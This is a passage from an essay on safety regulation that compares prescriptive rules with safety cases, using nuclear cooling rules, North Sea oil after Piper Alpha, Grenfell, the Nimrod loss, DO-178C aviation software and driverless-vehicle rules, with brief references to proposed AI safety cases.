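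The Dougall-Rohsenow formula is the best evidence for this view. For years, companies used it in approved safety calculations without knowing that it could overestimate cooling. The mistake did no harm because the other assumptions were so pessimistic. A realistic model built in 1974 would probably have contained similar mistakes, with much less margin to absorb them.

But this defence works only if regulators know which direction is the safe one. Engineers could be confident that assuming more heat would make a reactor safer. Password rules set stricter requirements on the assumption that these would improve security, but users responded in ways that undid much of the benefit. A margin also protects only against the accident that the rule describes, so the extra hundreds of degrees in the cooling calculation did not help the operators at Three Mile Island.

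### Devices against freezing

Standards bodies and regulators have several ways to keep an early rule from becoming permanent.

One way to avoid freezing immature practice is to publish a standard for trial use. Around 1970, many nuclear codes were labeled "Issued for Trial Use and Comment" for long periods, which was one reason the AEC still made applicants evaluate them. According to the NRC's released papers, even accepted codes kept acquiring new requirements through addenda. The trial label kept unproven codes from becoming law, but nothing obliged the committees to finish the trial, so applicants had no settled standard and had to make the case each time.

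Interim rules have a better record. The AEC put its interim criteria into effect immediately in June 1971 and had opened a proceeding to review them by the end of November, according to a court opinion published by Justia. The permanent rule replaced them after two and a half years. A full standard also replaced Britain's 1973 interim bridge rules, though that took nine years. In both cases the authorities had started work on the replacement and were under pressure to finish it. No replacement was under way for the AEC's permanent rule, which took 14 years to change.

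An expiry date would force regulators to revisit a rule, but the people who have invested in the rule rarely want one. In 1987 the NRC asked whether it should phase out Appendix K after some period. Of the 21 commenters who addressed the question, 17 wanted to keep Appendix K indefinitely, mostly because it was known to be cautious. Several added that it would be unfair to make a company pay for a new analysis it did not need. The NRC agreed, and even let companies keep the faulty heat-transfer formula in models it had already approved, until they made a change that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more. That condition worked as a kind of expiry clause, because once a company began to use up the margin that made the formula harmless, it could no longer use the formula in the conditions where the formula was wrong.

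Review dates are only a mild safeguard against outdated standards. ISO asks its members at least every five years whether to confirm, revise or withdraw each standard. A committee can meet that obligation by confirming the old text, which takes much less work than replacing it. NIST revised its identity guidance several times before 2017 without dropping the old approach to passwords. It lacked good evidence and someone willing to act on it, which a review date does not provide.

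The last device is a clause that allows an equivalent method, such as the 1988 amendment. Companies were slow to use it, and the NRC (1999) noted that most evaluations of emergency cooling still followed Appendix K. The agency had expected this to some extent, because not every plant stood to gain. A company with an approved model could keep using it at almost no cost, while a realistic model needed new experiments, an analysis of uncertainty and about a year of an NRC reviewer's time.

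Minners had also noticed that the draft did not specify how much caution the NRC would require in a realistic calculation, and called this a "fatal flaw" because reviewers would have to decide case by case. The NRC responded with guidance on acceptable methods, so even the flexible route soon had written expectations.

Old numbers can also stay in a standard because nobody remembers the reason for them. When the NRC reconsidered the 2 percent power margin in 1999, it could not find an explicit basis for the figure in the record of the 1974 rulemaking (quoted in Modeen, 2000, *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*). The rule mentioned "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which left open whether the margin also covered other uncertainties. A company with better instruments could not show that a smaller margin was safe without knowing what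 the original margin was meant to cover.

The NRC has kept trying to loosen the cooling rule. Its draft *Risk-Informed Revision to Emergency Core Cooling Requirements* would have let companies opt into a scheme that treated small and large pipe breaks differently. In 2025 the agency rejected a petition to change the accident analysis because, according to its *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, it was already addressing cooling performance in another way. The new Part 53 is also optional, so its effect will depend on whether developers find it cheaper to make their case under it than to seek exemptions from the old rules.

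## Why did some industries move from rules back to safety cases?

Some safety requirements become less prescriptive over time. Britain replaced detailed rules with safety cases on offshore oil platforms in 1992 and in defence software in 2004. In 2022 it passed a law requiring safety cases for tall residential buildings. The changes for platforms and buildings followed fires that killed dozens of people. But safety cases can fail too. In 2006 a British military aircraft caught fire and all 14 people on board died, a year after contractors and officials had finished its safety case.

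### British nuclear power began with arguments

In October 1957 one of the two plutonium-producing reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years*, the fire hastened the creation of an independent nuclear inspectorate, which had already been proposed. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959. At first the law covered only civilian power stations, so the new inspectors had no authority over Windscale.

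British nuclear regulation relied on safety cases from the start, so it did not have to return to them from rules. The operator has to show that a plant is safe, and the inspectors decide whether the argument is good enough. The inspectorate publishes safety assessment principles, which describe what it will look for in an acceptable case. These are primarily for the inspectors, unlike the American criteria of 1971, which were addressed to designers.

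This left British companies with the uncertainty that American utilities had complained about. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* says that in the early 1970s the inspectorate stopped construction at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the boiler design. The redesign took nearly 18 months. The national electricity company worried that inspectors would demand other changes late in construction, and this led to a preliminary safety report that the company submitted before building began. Britain thus reduced the uncertainty by moving the safety argument earlier, without writing a rule for boiler design.

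The principles grew out of a review of an American water-cooled reactor that the electricity company proposed to build at Sizewell. The inspectors had to work out whether it could meet British requirements developed for gas-cooled reactors. American developers of gas-cooled reactors had the opposite problem of meeting requirements written for water-cooled ones. A regulator that judges each case on its merits can still form expectations based on the designs it knows.

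### Offshore oil before and after Piper Alpha

Britain tried three ways of regulating offshore safety in under 30 years. At first, the government told companies to follow an industry code that had no legal force (Paterson, 2011, *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*). In December 1965 the drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank and 13 people died. An inquiry recommended binding rules but warned that generalisations about such a large and complex industry could be "inapt and dangerous". Parliament passed an Act in 1971 that allowed such rules to be made, but officials did not finish the eleven sets of regulations until 1980. The rules on controlling wells came last, when some of the largest fields in the North Sea were already producing.

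Meanwhile, factories on land were moving away from detailed rules. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens concluded that Britain had too much safety law, which encouraged people to see safety as the government's job. A 1974 Act replaced the detailed rules with general duties and created the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Offshore platforms kept their detailed rules and a separate inspectorate, which was part of the department that issued drilling licences.

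On 6 July 1988 the night shift on the Piper Alpha platform tried to restart a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Flammable liquid leaked and exploded, disabling the control room and the main power supply. Two connected platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, including two crew members of a rescue craft. Of those on the platform, 61 survived.

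Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a 13-month inquiry. Vielvoye (1990), who covered the report for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, wrote that Cullen found many regulations too restrictive because they "impose solutions rather than objectives", and that some had fallen behind the technology. Cullen saw a danger that companies would put compliance ahead of wider thinking about safety. According to Paterson, he also thought detailed rules were poorly suited to hazards that arise when several parts of a platform interact, as they had on Piper Alpha.

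The disaster is weaker evidence against rules than this suggests. The company, Occidental, already had a permit system to tell crews which equipment was out of service, but did not run it properly. Government inspectors visited in June 1987 and June 1988 and missed defects that Cullen considered obvious, which he blamed partly on a shortage of staff and poor guidance. Inspectors who miss obvious faults on a platform would probably miss faults in a written argument too.

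The reforms also dealt with this problem. They moved offshore safety to the HSE. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, a 1992 conference paper by Barrell, the HSE's head of offshore safety, reports that the budget was to rise from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95, and that the staff was to grow from about 100 to about 400 over three years.

Under the 1992 regulations, an operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and reduce them as far as was reasonably practicable. Barrell explains that an operator could reject a safety measure only by showing that its cost and trouble were out of proportion to the risk. The safety case also had to show that the operator's safety management was adequate. Once a transitional period ended in November 1995, no installation could operate until the HSE had accepted its safety case. This went further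 than the law for chemical plants on land, which required operators to give the HSE information but did not require the HSE to accept their conclusions.

Some detailed rules remained. Soon after the fire, the government had ordered companies to fit emergency shutdown valves to pipelines, and Cullen wanted specific measures in some other areas. Barrell rejected the suggestion that everything should be negotiable case by case, and said there had to be minimum standards.

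Some managers later feared that new fire and explosion regulations, with their approved code of practice, were bringing back prescriptive rules. Charles Woolfson, by contrast, complained in *Times Higher Education* that the industry dismissed any specific target as "old-fashioned" and used the language of goal-setting to win more discretion.

### Did safety cases reduce accidents?

The closest thing to a before-and-after study is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Based on the companies' own risk calculations rather than accident counts, it estimated that planned improvements on 13 installations could cut the risk of death by about 70 percent.

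The HSE in effect multiplied one worker's estimated yearly risk of death by the number of workers, counting two crews because one is ashore while the other works. One platform from 1978 had 155 people on board and a yearly risk of 3.9 in 1,000 per worker before the improvements, which gives 310 × 0.0039, or about 1.2 expected deaths a year. The improvements reduced the risk to 0.83 in 1,000 and the expected deaths to about 0.26 a year. Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19.

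The starting figure of 4 deaths a year looks too high to apply to the whole industry. The 13 installations had only about 8 percent of the offshore workforce, so the same average risk everywhere would have meant about 50 deaths a year, far more than occurred in the British North Sea in an ordinary year. Either the calculations overstated the risk or these installations were unusually dangerous. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction, and their owners were modifying them partly for commercial reasons. The HSE acknowledged most of these limits and did not credit the regulations with the whole reduction.

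Death counts would not settle the question either. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* points out that major disasters have pushed up the North Sea's fatality statistics. Almost any period without a disaster would look good compared with one that includes 1988, whatever the regulations were. The new regime also arrived at the same time as a new regulator, more inspectors, the shutdown valves and the shock of the fire.

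The HSE's records of its own reviews are more informative. By March 1995 its assessors had sent companies 588 notes about problems that had to be, or might have to be, resolved before their safety cases could be accepted. Some companies added fire protection or replaced equipment as a result. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain after failing to show that the risks were tolerable. An inspector enforcing a good set of rules might have obtained some of these changes too.

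The HSE put the cost of complying with the safety case regulations at between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72 percent said the requirement made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. But almost a quarter believed that a safety case was a set of instructions from the HSE to the company, rather than the company's argument to the HSE that it was managing the risks.

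The HSE later became worried about the condition of offshore equipment and had about 100 installations inspected. Its 2007 report found that structures were in reasonable shape, but that some pipes and valves were deteriorating and companies had trouble tracking which equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance. A safety case was supposed to be a "living document" that kept up with such changes. The HSE had already replaced compulsory resubmission every three years with a review every five years, because each new round of paperwork seemed to achieve less. Paterson still prefers safety cases, arguing that no regulator could write adequate detailed rules for such a complex industry, and thinks the regulator should concentrate on finding what companies fail to notice.

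### The United States after Deepwater Horizon

The United States faced a similar choice after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A presidential commission recommended both stronger prescriptive standards and a facility-by-facility approach similar to the North Sea safety case.

The government adopted only part of this. Like Britain after Piper Alpha, it separated safety regulation from the collection of oil revenue. It required operators to run safety and environmental management programmes, mainly by making a voluntary American Petroleum Institute practice mandatory. In 2016 it also issued detailed rules on well control. But it did not require a regulator to accept a safety case before an installation could operate.

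American opponents of safety cases could point out that BP, which was in charge of the well, had worked under the British regime for years. The legal scholar Rena Steinzor argued that this experience might have contributed to BP's attitude to risk. Paterson disagreed, but advised the United States to borrow selectively from the British system rather than copy all of it. A British parliamentary committee judged Britain's regime superior to the American one, but worried that companies were still reacting to disasters instead of planning for the worst case, a habit that safety cases were meant to correct.

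### Defence software

Britain's Ministry of Defence changed its software standards without a disaster to prompt it. In the 1990s, Defence Standard 00-55 told contractors how to develop software that lives depended on. For example, they had to describe in mathematical notation what the program should do, and use formal proof and analysis to check the code against that description. A companion standard, 00-56, covered the analysis of hazards.

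In December 2004 a new version of 00-56 replaced both. It required the contractor to produce a safety case, with evidence in proportion to the risk, but left the choice of methods open. One reason was that the ministry was buying more civil and ready-made products, whose makers had followed other standards and could not redevelop the software by the ministry's preferred method. Supporters of the change also argued that following a method shows how a team worked, which is only indirect evidence that the program is safe.

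The new freedom made evaluation harder. *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases* notes that an assessor's confidence also depends on how novel the argument is and how experienced the people involved are, and that certification often leaves these factors implicit. It says both users and regulators need to be "intelligent customers" who consider them openly. In 2016 the ministry brought 00-55 back in a new form, as a full standard. In this version, the ministry points contractors towards recognised civil software standards and asks them to deal with any gaps. The requirements had partly hardened again within 12 years, though around other organisations' methods rather than those the ministry had prescribed in the 1990s.

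### Tall buildings after Grenfell

The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in June 2017. Flames spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels with a combustible plastic core. Piper Alpha had operated under detailed rules, but English building law was already goal-based. Since the 1980s it had required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire" and left the methods to non-binding government guidance.

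The guidance did not make clear whether tall buildings could use cladding panels with a plastic core, which was the most important question. It restricted combustible insulation and "filler material" in tall buildings, but people in the industry disagreed about whether the core counted as filler. Another passage accepted panels with a certain surface fire rating, which was a poor guide to how the whole panel would burn. Many designers treated following the guidance as complying with the law. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the guidance was badly flawed and that officials had known combustible cladding was dangerous and had not acted.

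The government responded with both a stricter rule and a requirement for safety cases. In 2018 it banned combustible materials in the external walls of new residential buildings more than 18 metres tall. The same year the engineer Judith Hackitt, a former chair of the HSE's governing body, completed a review that recommended safety cases for high-rise housing. The Building Safety Act 2022 made safety cases a legal duty for occupied residential buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. The people responsible for such a building must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, take all reasonable steps to control them, and explain in a safety case report how they have done so.

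I think this combination makes sense. Builders who haven't yet chosen the wall materials can easily follow a ban. Existing towers differ in their layout, alterations and state of repair, so a single rule would miss many of their problems. But a goal with vague guidance can be worse than a crude rule. A properly enforced ban on combustible panels would have kept the cladding off Grenfell Tower.

### Nimrod: the safety case that assumed safety

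On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had most likely overflowed and reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review, which the government published in October 2009.

The Ministry of Defence had made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. The safety case should have revealed the danger, because the design flaws had been there for many years and there had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

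The summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* describes how each check failed. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work but left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire around the hot pipe, was both. BAE did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's own team then handled the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ was supposed to give independent advice, but it approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

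Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case therefore started from the conclusion it was meant to establish. The engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft could have challenged this assumption, but they had no part in writing the case, and few of them knew it existed.

Safety cases outside the armed forces had similar faults. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, points out that Lord Cullen heard such complaints about railway safety cases during the inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Witnesses described documents written by outside consultants, and audits that checked the paperwork but not what happened in practice. Cullen had recommended safety cases for oil platforms partly because detailed rules encouraged a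 compliance mentality. A decade later, he heard that railway companies wrote their safety cases mainly to comply with regulations.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, and believed that a careful one would have prevented the accident. The review recommended shorter documents, written by the armed forces themselves with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. It also proposed renaming them "risk cases", in which the armed forces would argue that the risks are under control, and say where they are not, without claiming that the system is simply safe.

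### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the software safety specialist who drew lessons from steam boilers, argues more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* and other papers that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A developer who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect favourable evidence and miss the rest. As Andrew Rae summarised the argument in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a regulator who reads such a case may also start to think like the developer, when the regulator's job is to oppose the developer. Leveson also objects that there is little evidence that safety cases work.

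Peter Ladkin, another safety specialist, asked in the same discussion why confirmation bias did not also ruin civil aviation, where engineers approve designs on the regulator's behalf. Leveson (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, replied that Ladkin was defining the bias much more narrowly than psychologists do. A critic in the same source added that some companies present the same argument for the same equipment to both aviation certifiers and regulators who require safety cases. The critic saw no systematic bias in either setting.

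This is a fair reply to the claim that safety cases create the bias, but a good rule still has the advantage of applying whether or not the developer thinks of the hazard. If a rule had required fire suppression wherever fuel could reach a hot pipe, an inspector could have found the Nimrod's fault by looking. Rules cover only hazards that their drafters knew about, but engineers had understood this kind of danger for decades, so it was a good candidate for a rule.

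Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases in *Safety Cases*, but concede that the evidence for their value is poor. The main study they found relied on published literature and on interviews in which people assessed their own practices. They reject some objections, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but take confirmation bias seriously. They mainly argue that most other safety methods lack good evidence too, because no company will develop the same system twice to compare two methods. They would therefore ask where safety cases work better than the alternatives, and why.

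One possible remedy for the bias is to have somebody argue the other side. Leveson has suggested that the analysis should try to show that a system is unsafe. In a related proposal for AI, Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a regulator read a "risk case" against a model alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

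I think that objection confuses two proposals that are both called a "risk case". Haddon-Cave's was an improved safety case, and he mainly proposed changing who wrote it and what it claimed. Clymer's is a separate argument by people whose task is to find reasons against deployment. The ministry's rejection of the first gives little reason to reject the second. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but nobody whose job was to argue that the aircraft was dangerous.

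## Can a standard keep the argument that justifies it?

When a committee turns an argument into a list of requirements, it usually keeps the conclusions and leaves out the reasoning, as with the invented lift rule and the NRC's 2 percent power margin. The best-documented example is DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, whose drafters never fully wrote down the argument behind it. Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon of NASA spent years reconstructing that argument.

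### The missing argument in DO-178C

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published the first version of DO-178, its software standard, in 1982 and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992. A joint American and European committee met from 2005 to 2011 to produce the update, DO-178C. The FAA accepts compliance as one way to satisfy its airworthiness regulations for software, so the standard is formally guidance.

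A separate safety assessment gives each program a level, based on the worst that could happen if it malfunctioned. Level A software could contribute to a catastrophe, while Level E software cannot affect how the aircraft flies and has no objectives to meet. The standard lists more objectives at each level from D up to A, such as making the program's requirements accurate and consistent. A developer can choose its own methods if the regulator agrees, but it has to meet every objective for the level.

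The standard rarely explains why meeting its objectives makes software safe. In 2012 the FAA and NASA agreed to a project to express the implied reasoning as a safety case. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) divided each argument into a conclusion, the premises that support it, and a "warrant" that explains why the premises are enough. They used the standard's own wording where they could, guessed as little as possible, and judged the argument only after writing it out. Where neither the standard nor its companion volumes gave a reason, they simply asserted in the warrant that the premises were sufficient.

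They also separated claims about the program from claims about the work behind it, such as version tracking. The latter mainly affect how far anyone should trust the evidence. FAA specialists and other engineers reviewed the drafts, and nobody at the public presentations strongly doubted that the reconstruction was faithful. An earlier project at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, had followed the chapters of DO-178B so closely that its main claim was that the developer had taken DO-178B into account. Its argument could therefore establish compliance but not safety.

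### From one objective to the safety claim

The argument for Level D is the shortest. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a program shows the cabin crew the temperature in each part of an aircraft. The aircraft's designers want the display to be right to within one degree. The programmers turn this into more detailed requirements, such as how often to read each sensor. The reconstructed argument then runs as follows:

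1. Review records show that the detailed requirements comply with the designers' requirements, which is one of the standard's objectives.
2. The records also show that the detailed requirements are accurate and consistent, and that the developer can trace them back to the designers' requirements.
3. The detailed requirements are therefore a satisfactory version of what the designers asked for.
4. Tests show that the finished program meets the detailed requirements and works on the aircraft's computer.
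5. The program therefore does what the designers asked for.
6. A separate safety process has made sure that what the designers asked for is safe, so the program performs its function at an acceptable level of safety.

The final step is justified because a program that correctly implements a safe set of requirements should be safe too. DO-178C supports this step by requiring programmers to report any requirements they added themselves. For example, if they decide that a display should go blank when a sensor fails, they must tell the safety assessors, since the designers may never have considered that behavior.

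The step to the third claim is weaker. Nothing in the standard or its companion documents explains why compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are enough for Level D, so Holloway and Graydon could only assert that they are. At Level C, the developer must also show that the program's algorithms are accurate. An inaccurate algorithm could presumably cause trouble at Level D too, but the standard doesn't explain why developers can skip the check there.

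### What the experts could not agree on

The committee behind DO-178C tried to write a comprehensive rationale. According to Holloway and Graydon, its members generally agreed that the standard needed nearly all of its objectives, but they agreed much less about the reasons, and less still about why an objective applied at one level and not another. Holloway and Graydon thought that if the NASA project had guessed at the reasons, every reader would have found something to dispute, and the first outside review would almost certainly have derailed the work.

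In some cases there was probably never one agreed argument to preserve. One committee member might support requiring a review because it catches mistakes, and another because it forces programmers to write clearly. Both can vote for the same text, but anyone who later wants to relax the requirement has no agreed purpose to test the change against. Holloway and Graydon suspect that the missing reasons also help explain why applicants report such different treatment from different assessors.

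The reconstruction also revealed that no objective requires anyone to show that the software requirements are complete, even though the whole argument rests on the developer's documents and the standard expects these to be complete. The argument also depends heavily on the separate safety process. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would serve an industry poorly if its programmers usually write their own requirements. They also question whether the safety process can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

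They still found the main arguments generally adequate, but they could not judge the supporting ones in the abstract, because those depend heavily on what a particular developer's documents contain. They saw this as a reason for the FAA's long-standing practice of approving software only for specific products.

### Does DO-178C work?

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, presents DO-178 as a model, saying that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under it. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) called a very similar record "comforting and surprising", because nobody had published data showing why the standard worked. Daniels feared that companies trying to cut costs might drop an objective that mattered.

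The record also excludes an important kind of accident. Daniels cites a collection of computer-related incidents in which the software had usually followed its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances that nobody had foreseen. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw after its software delayed the braking systems, because the touchdown did not meet the designers' conditions for recognising a landing. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software working as Boeing had specified repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. DO-178C leaves the safety of such specifications to other processes, so these accidents are weak evidence about the standard itself, but they do show that it would give little protection on its own.

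Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* gives further reasons for doubting the argument from history. Careful companies might both comply with the standard and build safe software, without the compliance making the software safe. Different aircraft may have followed different versions of the standard, and anecdotes suggest that some assessors are more lenient than others.

Serious failures are also too rare for counting them to show how well a standard works. The usual target for a critical function such as flight control is no more than one failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours a year. Even if a function failed ten times as often as the target allows, the fleet would average only one failure in about 33 years. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini,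 2014) therefore looks for another way to evaluate software standards. It proposes experiments on a theory that starts from assessors' confidence that a program has no faults and predicts how long the program will run without failing.

Any test also needs a definition of success. Graydon and Holloway point out that a standard might reduce uncertainty about safety or prevent particular mistakes, but it might also keep incompetent companies out of the market or give regulators leverage over developers. Some participants at their workshop thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without any standard.

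Researchers could compare the faults in software built to different standards, but companies keep most of that data private. They could test each required technique separately, but a technique's value may depend on which others a team uses. They could also survey assessors to see whether they interpret an objective the same way. The survey could reveal a defect in the standard, but not show that the standard makes software safer.

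Daniels suggested a more practical experiment with an existing open-source program. One team would check it to Level D, while another would check it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Researchers could then compare the faults found with the effort spent. Daniels also cited data from Andy German, who used static analysis (examining code without running it) on military transport aircraft software and found no significant difference in anomalies between Level A and Level B. Static analysis misses many kinds of fault, but this result does not support the idea that the extra work at Level A is worthwhile.

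Evidence comparing standards with safety cases is no stronger. In 2013 Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York applied both approaches on paper to the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes. They concluded the two complement each other, because developers who follow a prescriptive standard can still use an argument to explain how their evidence supports safety. The exercise did not measure faults or accidents, and Kelly had developed the most popular notation for writing safety cases. It helps show how to combine the methods, but a regulator can't use it to determine which one makes software safer.

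### Standards that require an argument

A standard can preserve the reasoning by making each developer write it out and by telling assessors what to look for. UL 4600, an American standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case that covers a long list of topics and hazards. Some entries are compulsory, while the developer may omit others if it gives a reason. An independent assessor checks the safety case. The standard does not prescribe a design or a minimum number of test miles, so the developer chooses its argument and most of its evidence.

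The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering vehicles that include cars, buses and lorries. The forum adopted a parallel "global technical regulation" at the same session. Countries may write that one into their own law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says it took roughly ten years to finalise.

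Under the technical regulation, manufacturers must run a safety management system and test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also document a safety case for the whole task of driving, and monitor and report on safety after the vehicles enter service. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that both drafts relied more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

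This leaves much to the judgment of whoever reads the safety case, so two national authorities could accept very different evidence for the same kind of vehicle. Many people believe that such rules need more competent regulators than prescriptive rules do, but the claim lacked good evidence when Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, proposed experiments to test it.

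Guidance could make the authorities more consistent. The draft UN guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* offers explanations and examples without adding obligations. But American reactor guides were also optional, and applicants found it very hard to depart from them. If authorities come to expect the UN examples, manufacturers may copy them, and the safety case could become a form to fill in. As happened with the Nimrod aircraft, a compulsory safety case can be worthless when its writers assume from the start that the system is safe.

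### Templates with a fixed argument

A template standardises more of the reasoning. In *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, Wassyng, Singh and colleagues propose that companies, regulators and academics together write an almost complete safety case for each type of product. The template would set out the claims, the reasoning that connects them, the evidence required for each claim and the criteria for accepting that evidence. A manufacturer would then add the details and test results for its own device.

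Wassyng and colleagues developed the idea for infusion pumps, which deliver fluids such as insulin into a patient's body. Standards already governed how companies developed medical software, but the pumps failed so often that in 2010 the FDA strongly recommended that makers submit a safety case with each new one. Some patients died because of buffer overflows, programming errors in which a program writes data into memory reserved for something else. Commercial tools could easily have found such errors.

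The FDA later recommended that makers run these tools on all of a pump's software. Wassyng and colleagues use this recommendation to show what one branch of a template would contain. The claim is that the software is free of common runtime errors, the argument is that the tool found no unresolved problems, and the evidence is the tool's results. A maker that also uses a safer programming language can add that to the case. The FDA's controls for retinal software list the evidence a maker must provide but don't set out an argument connecting it to safety.

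The top of the template would be the same for every pump, with claims such as that the requirements are correct and that the pump meets them without introducing new hazards. Differences between products would appear further down. *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues, describes insulin pumps with a built-in light, which need an extra branch on matters such as battery use. Pumps that receive glucose readings directly from a meter need a different security argument from pumps whose users type the readings in. A maker that does something the template doesn't cover can change the argument but must mark the change.

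A common structure would help the FDA's reviewers, who read thousands of submissions a year, learn where such arguments tend to be weak. It would also give companies a public example to study, since most industrial safety cases are secret.

Wassyng and colleagues worry about "mindless compliance", in which developers fill in a template's blanks without thinking. They would make developers explain why each piece of evidence meets the criteria. That should help, but a company in a hurry could copy the explanation from its previous pump. A mistake or omission in the template could also spread to every product that uses it, although the community could then correct it for everyone at once.

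The proposal also assumes that products of one type are similar enough to share an argument. Wassyng and colleagues have only preliminary results on this, and they acknowledge that the proposal cannot yet handle systems assembled from other systems. Health standards have so far taken a more general approach. The specification described in the Australian Digital Health Agency's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) sets requirements for safety cases across health software and medical devices, rather than providing a ready-made argument for one type of device.

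### Publishing the reasons

A committee can also keep ordinary requirements and print the reason beside each one. *The Indispensable Role of Rationale in Safety Standards* (Knight and Rowanhill, 2016) treats such a rationale as essential to a safety standard. The requirement stays fixed and easy to check, and a company can use the reason to argue for an exception or to notice that the requirement does not suit its system.

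*A Standard for Standards* (Knight, 2012) quotes an American defence standard that gives software designers a long list of measures to consider. One is "N-version design", the use of several separately written programs, a method Leveson criticised. If the list stated that the method depends on the versions failing independently, a designer would know what to check before relying on it.

The lift standard could likewise state that the tenfold margin assumes monthly inspections and a modest speed. This would warn the builder of the fast lift in the tower. But Huehn explains in *Rationales for Standards* that published reasons are usually not binding, partly to keep the requirements short and to avoid contradictions between the two texts. The builder could ignore the warning and still comply. So the committee would have to put the most important assumptions into the requirement itself, as HSE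 does when it recognises good practice only in defined circumstances.

Readers also need access to the reasons. *Safety Standards* (Knight, 2014) proposed a funding model that would make standards free to read while still earning money for the bodies that write them.

DO-178C already has a partial rationale. One of its companion volumes contains answers to 84 common questions, 21 discussion papers and a brief account of the reasons for some objectives. According to Graydon and Holloway, these do not form an overall argument. Gilruth's team at NACA gave reasons for each of its requirements on how aircraft should handle, but it had flight tests to settle disagreements. The DO-178C committee had little comparable data, so a fuller rationale would probably have had to record several competing reasons for some objectives. That record would still help a later committee see which objectives most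 needed testing before it changed them.

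## When is a written rule better than judging each case?

A committee that writes a requirement and records its reasons does work that reviewers could otherwise do one case at a time. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how many later cases the requirement will settle. The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed this choice for laws in general in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), and his analysis fits much of the history of safety rules.

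### Kaplow's analysis

Lawyers and engineers use the word "standard" in nearly opposite ways. Kaplow defines a rule as a command whose content officials settle in advance, such as a speed limit of 60 miles per hour. A legal standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content only when somebody applies it to a case. An engineering standard that sets a number is therefore a rule in Kaplow's sense, while a requirement to submit a convincing safety case is closer to a legal standard.

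A written rule typically takes more work to create, because officials have to decide the answer before any case arises. Judging each case takes more work every time, since the people involved have to figure out what the law requires and an adjudicator then has to do the same. If 10,000 drivers use a road every day, it makes sense for engineers to study the road once and put up a sign. For a track that opens one afternoon a year, it may be less work to judge any reckless driver afterwards.

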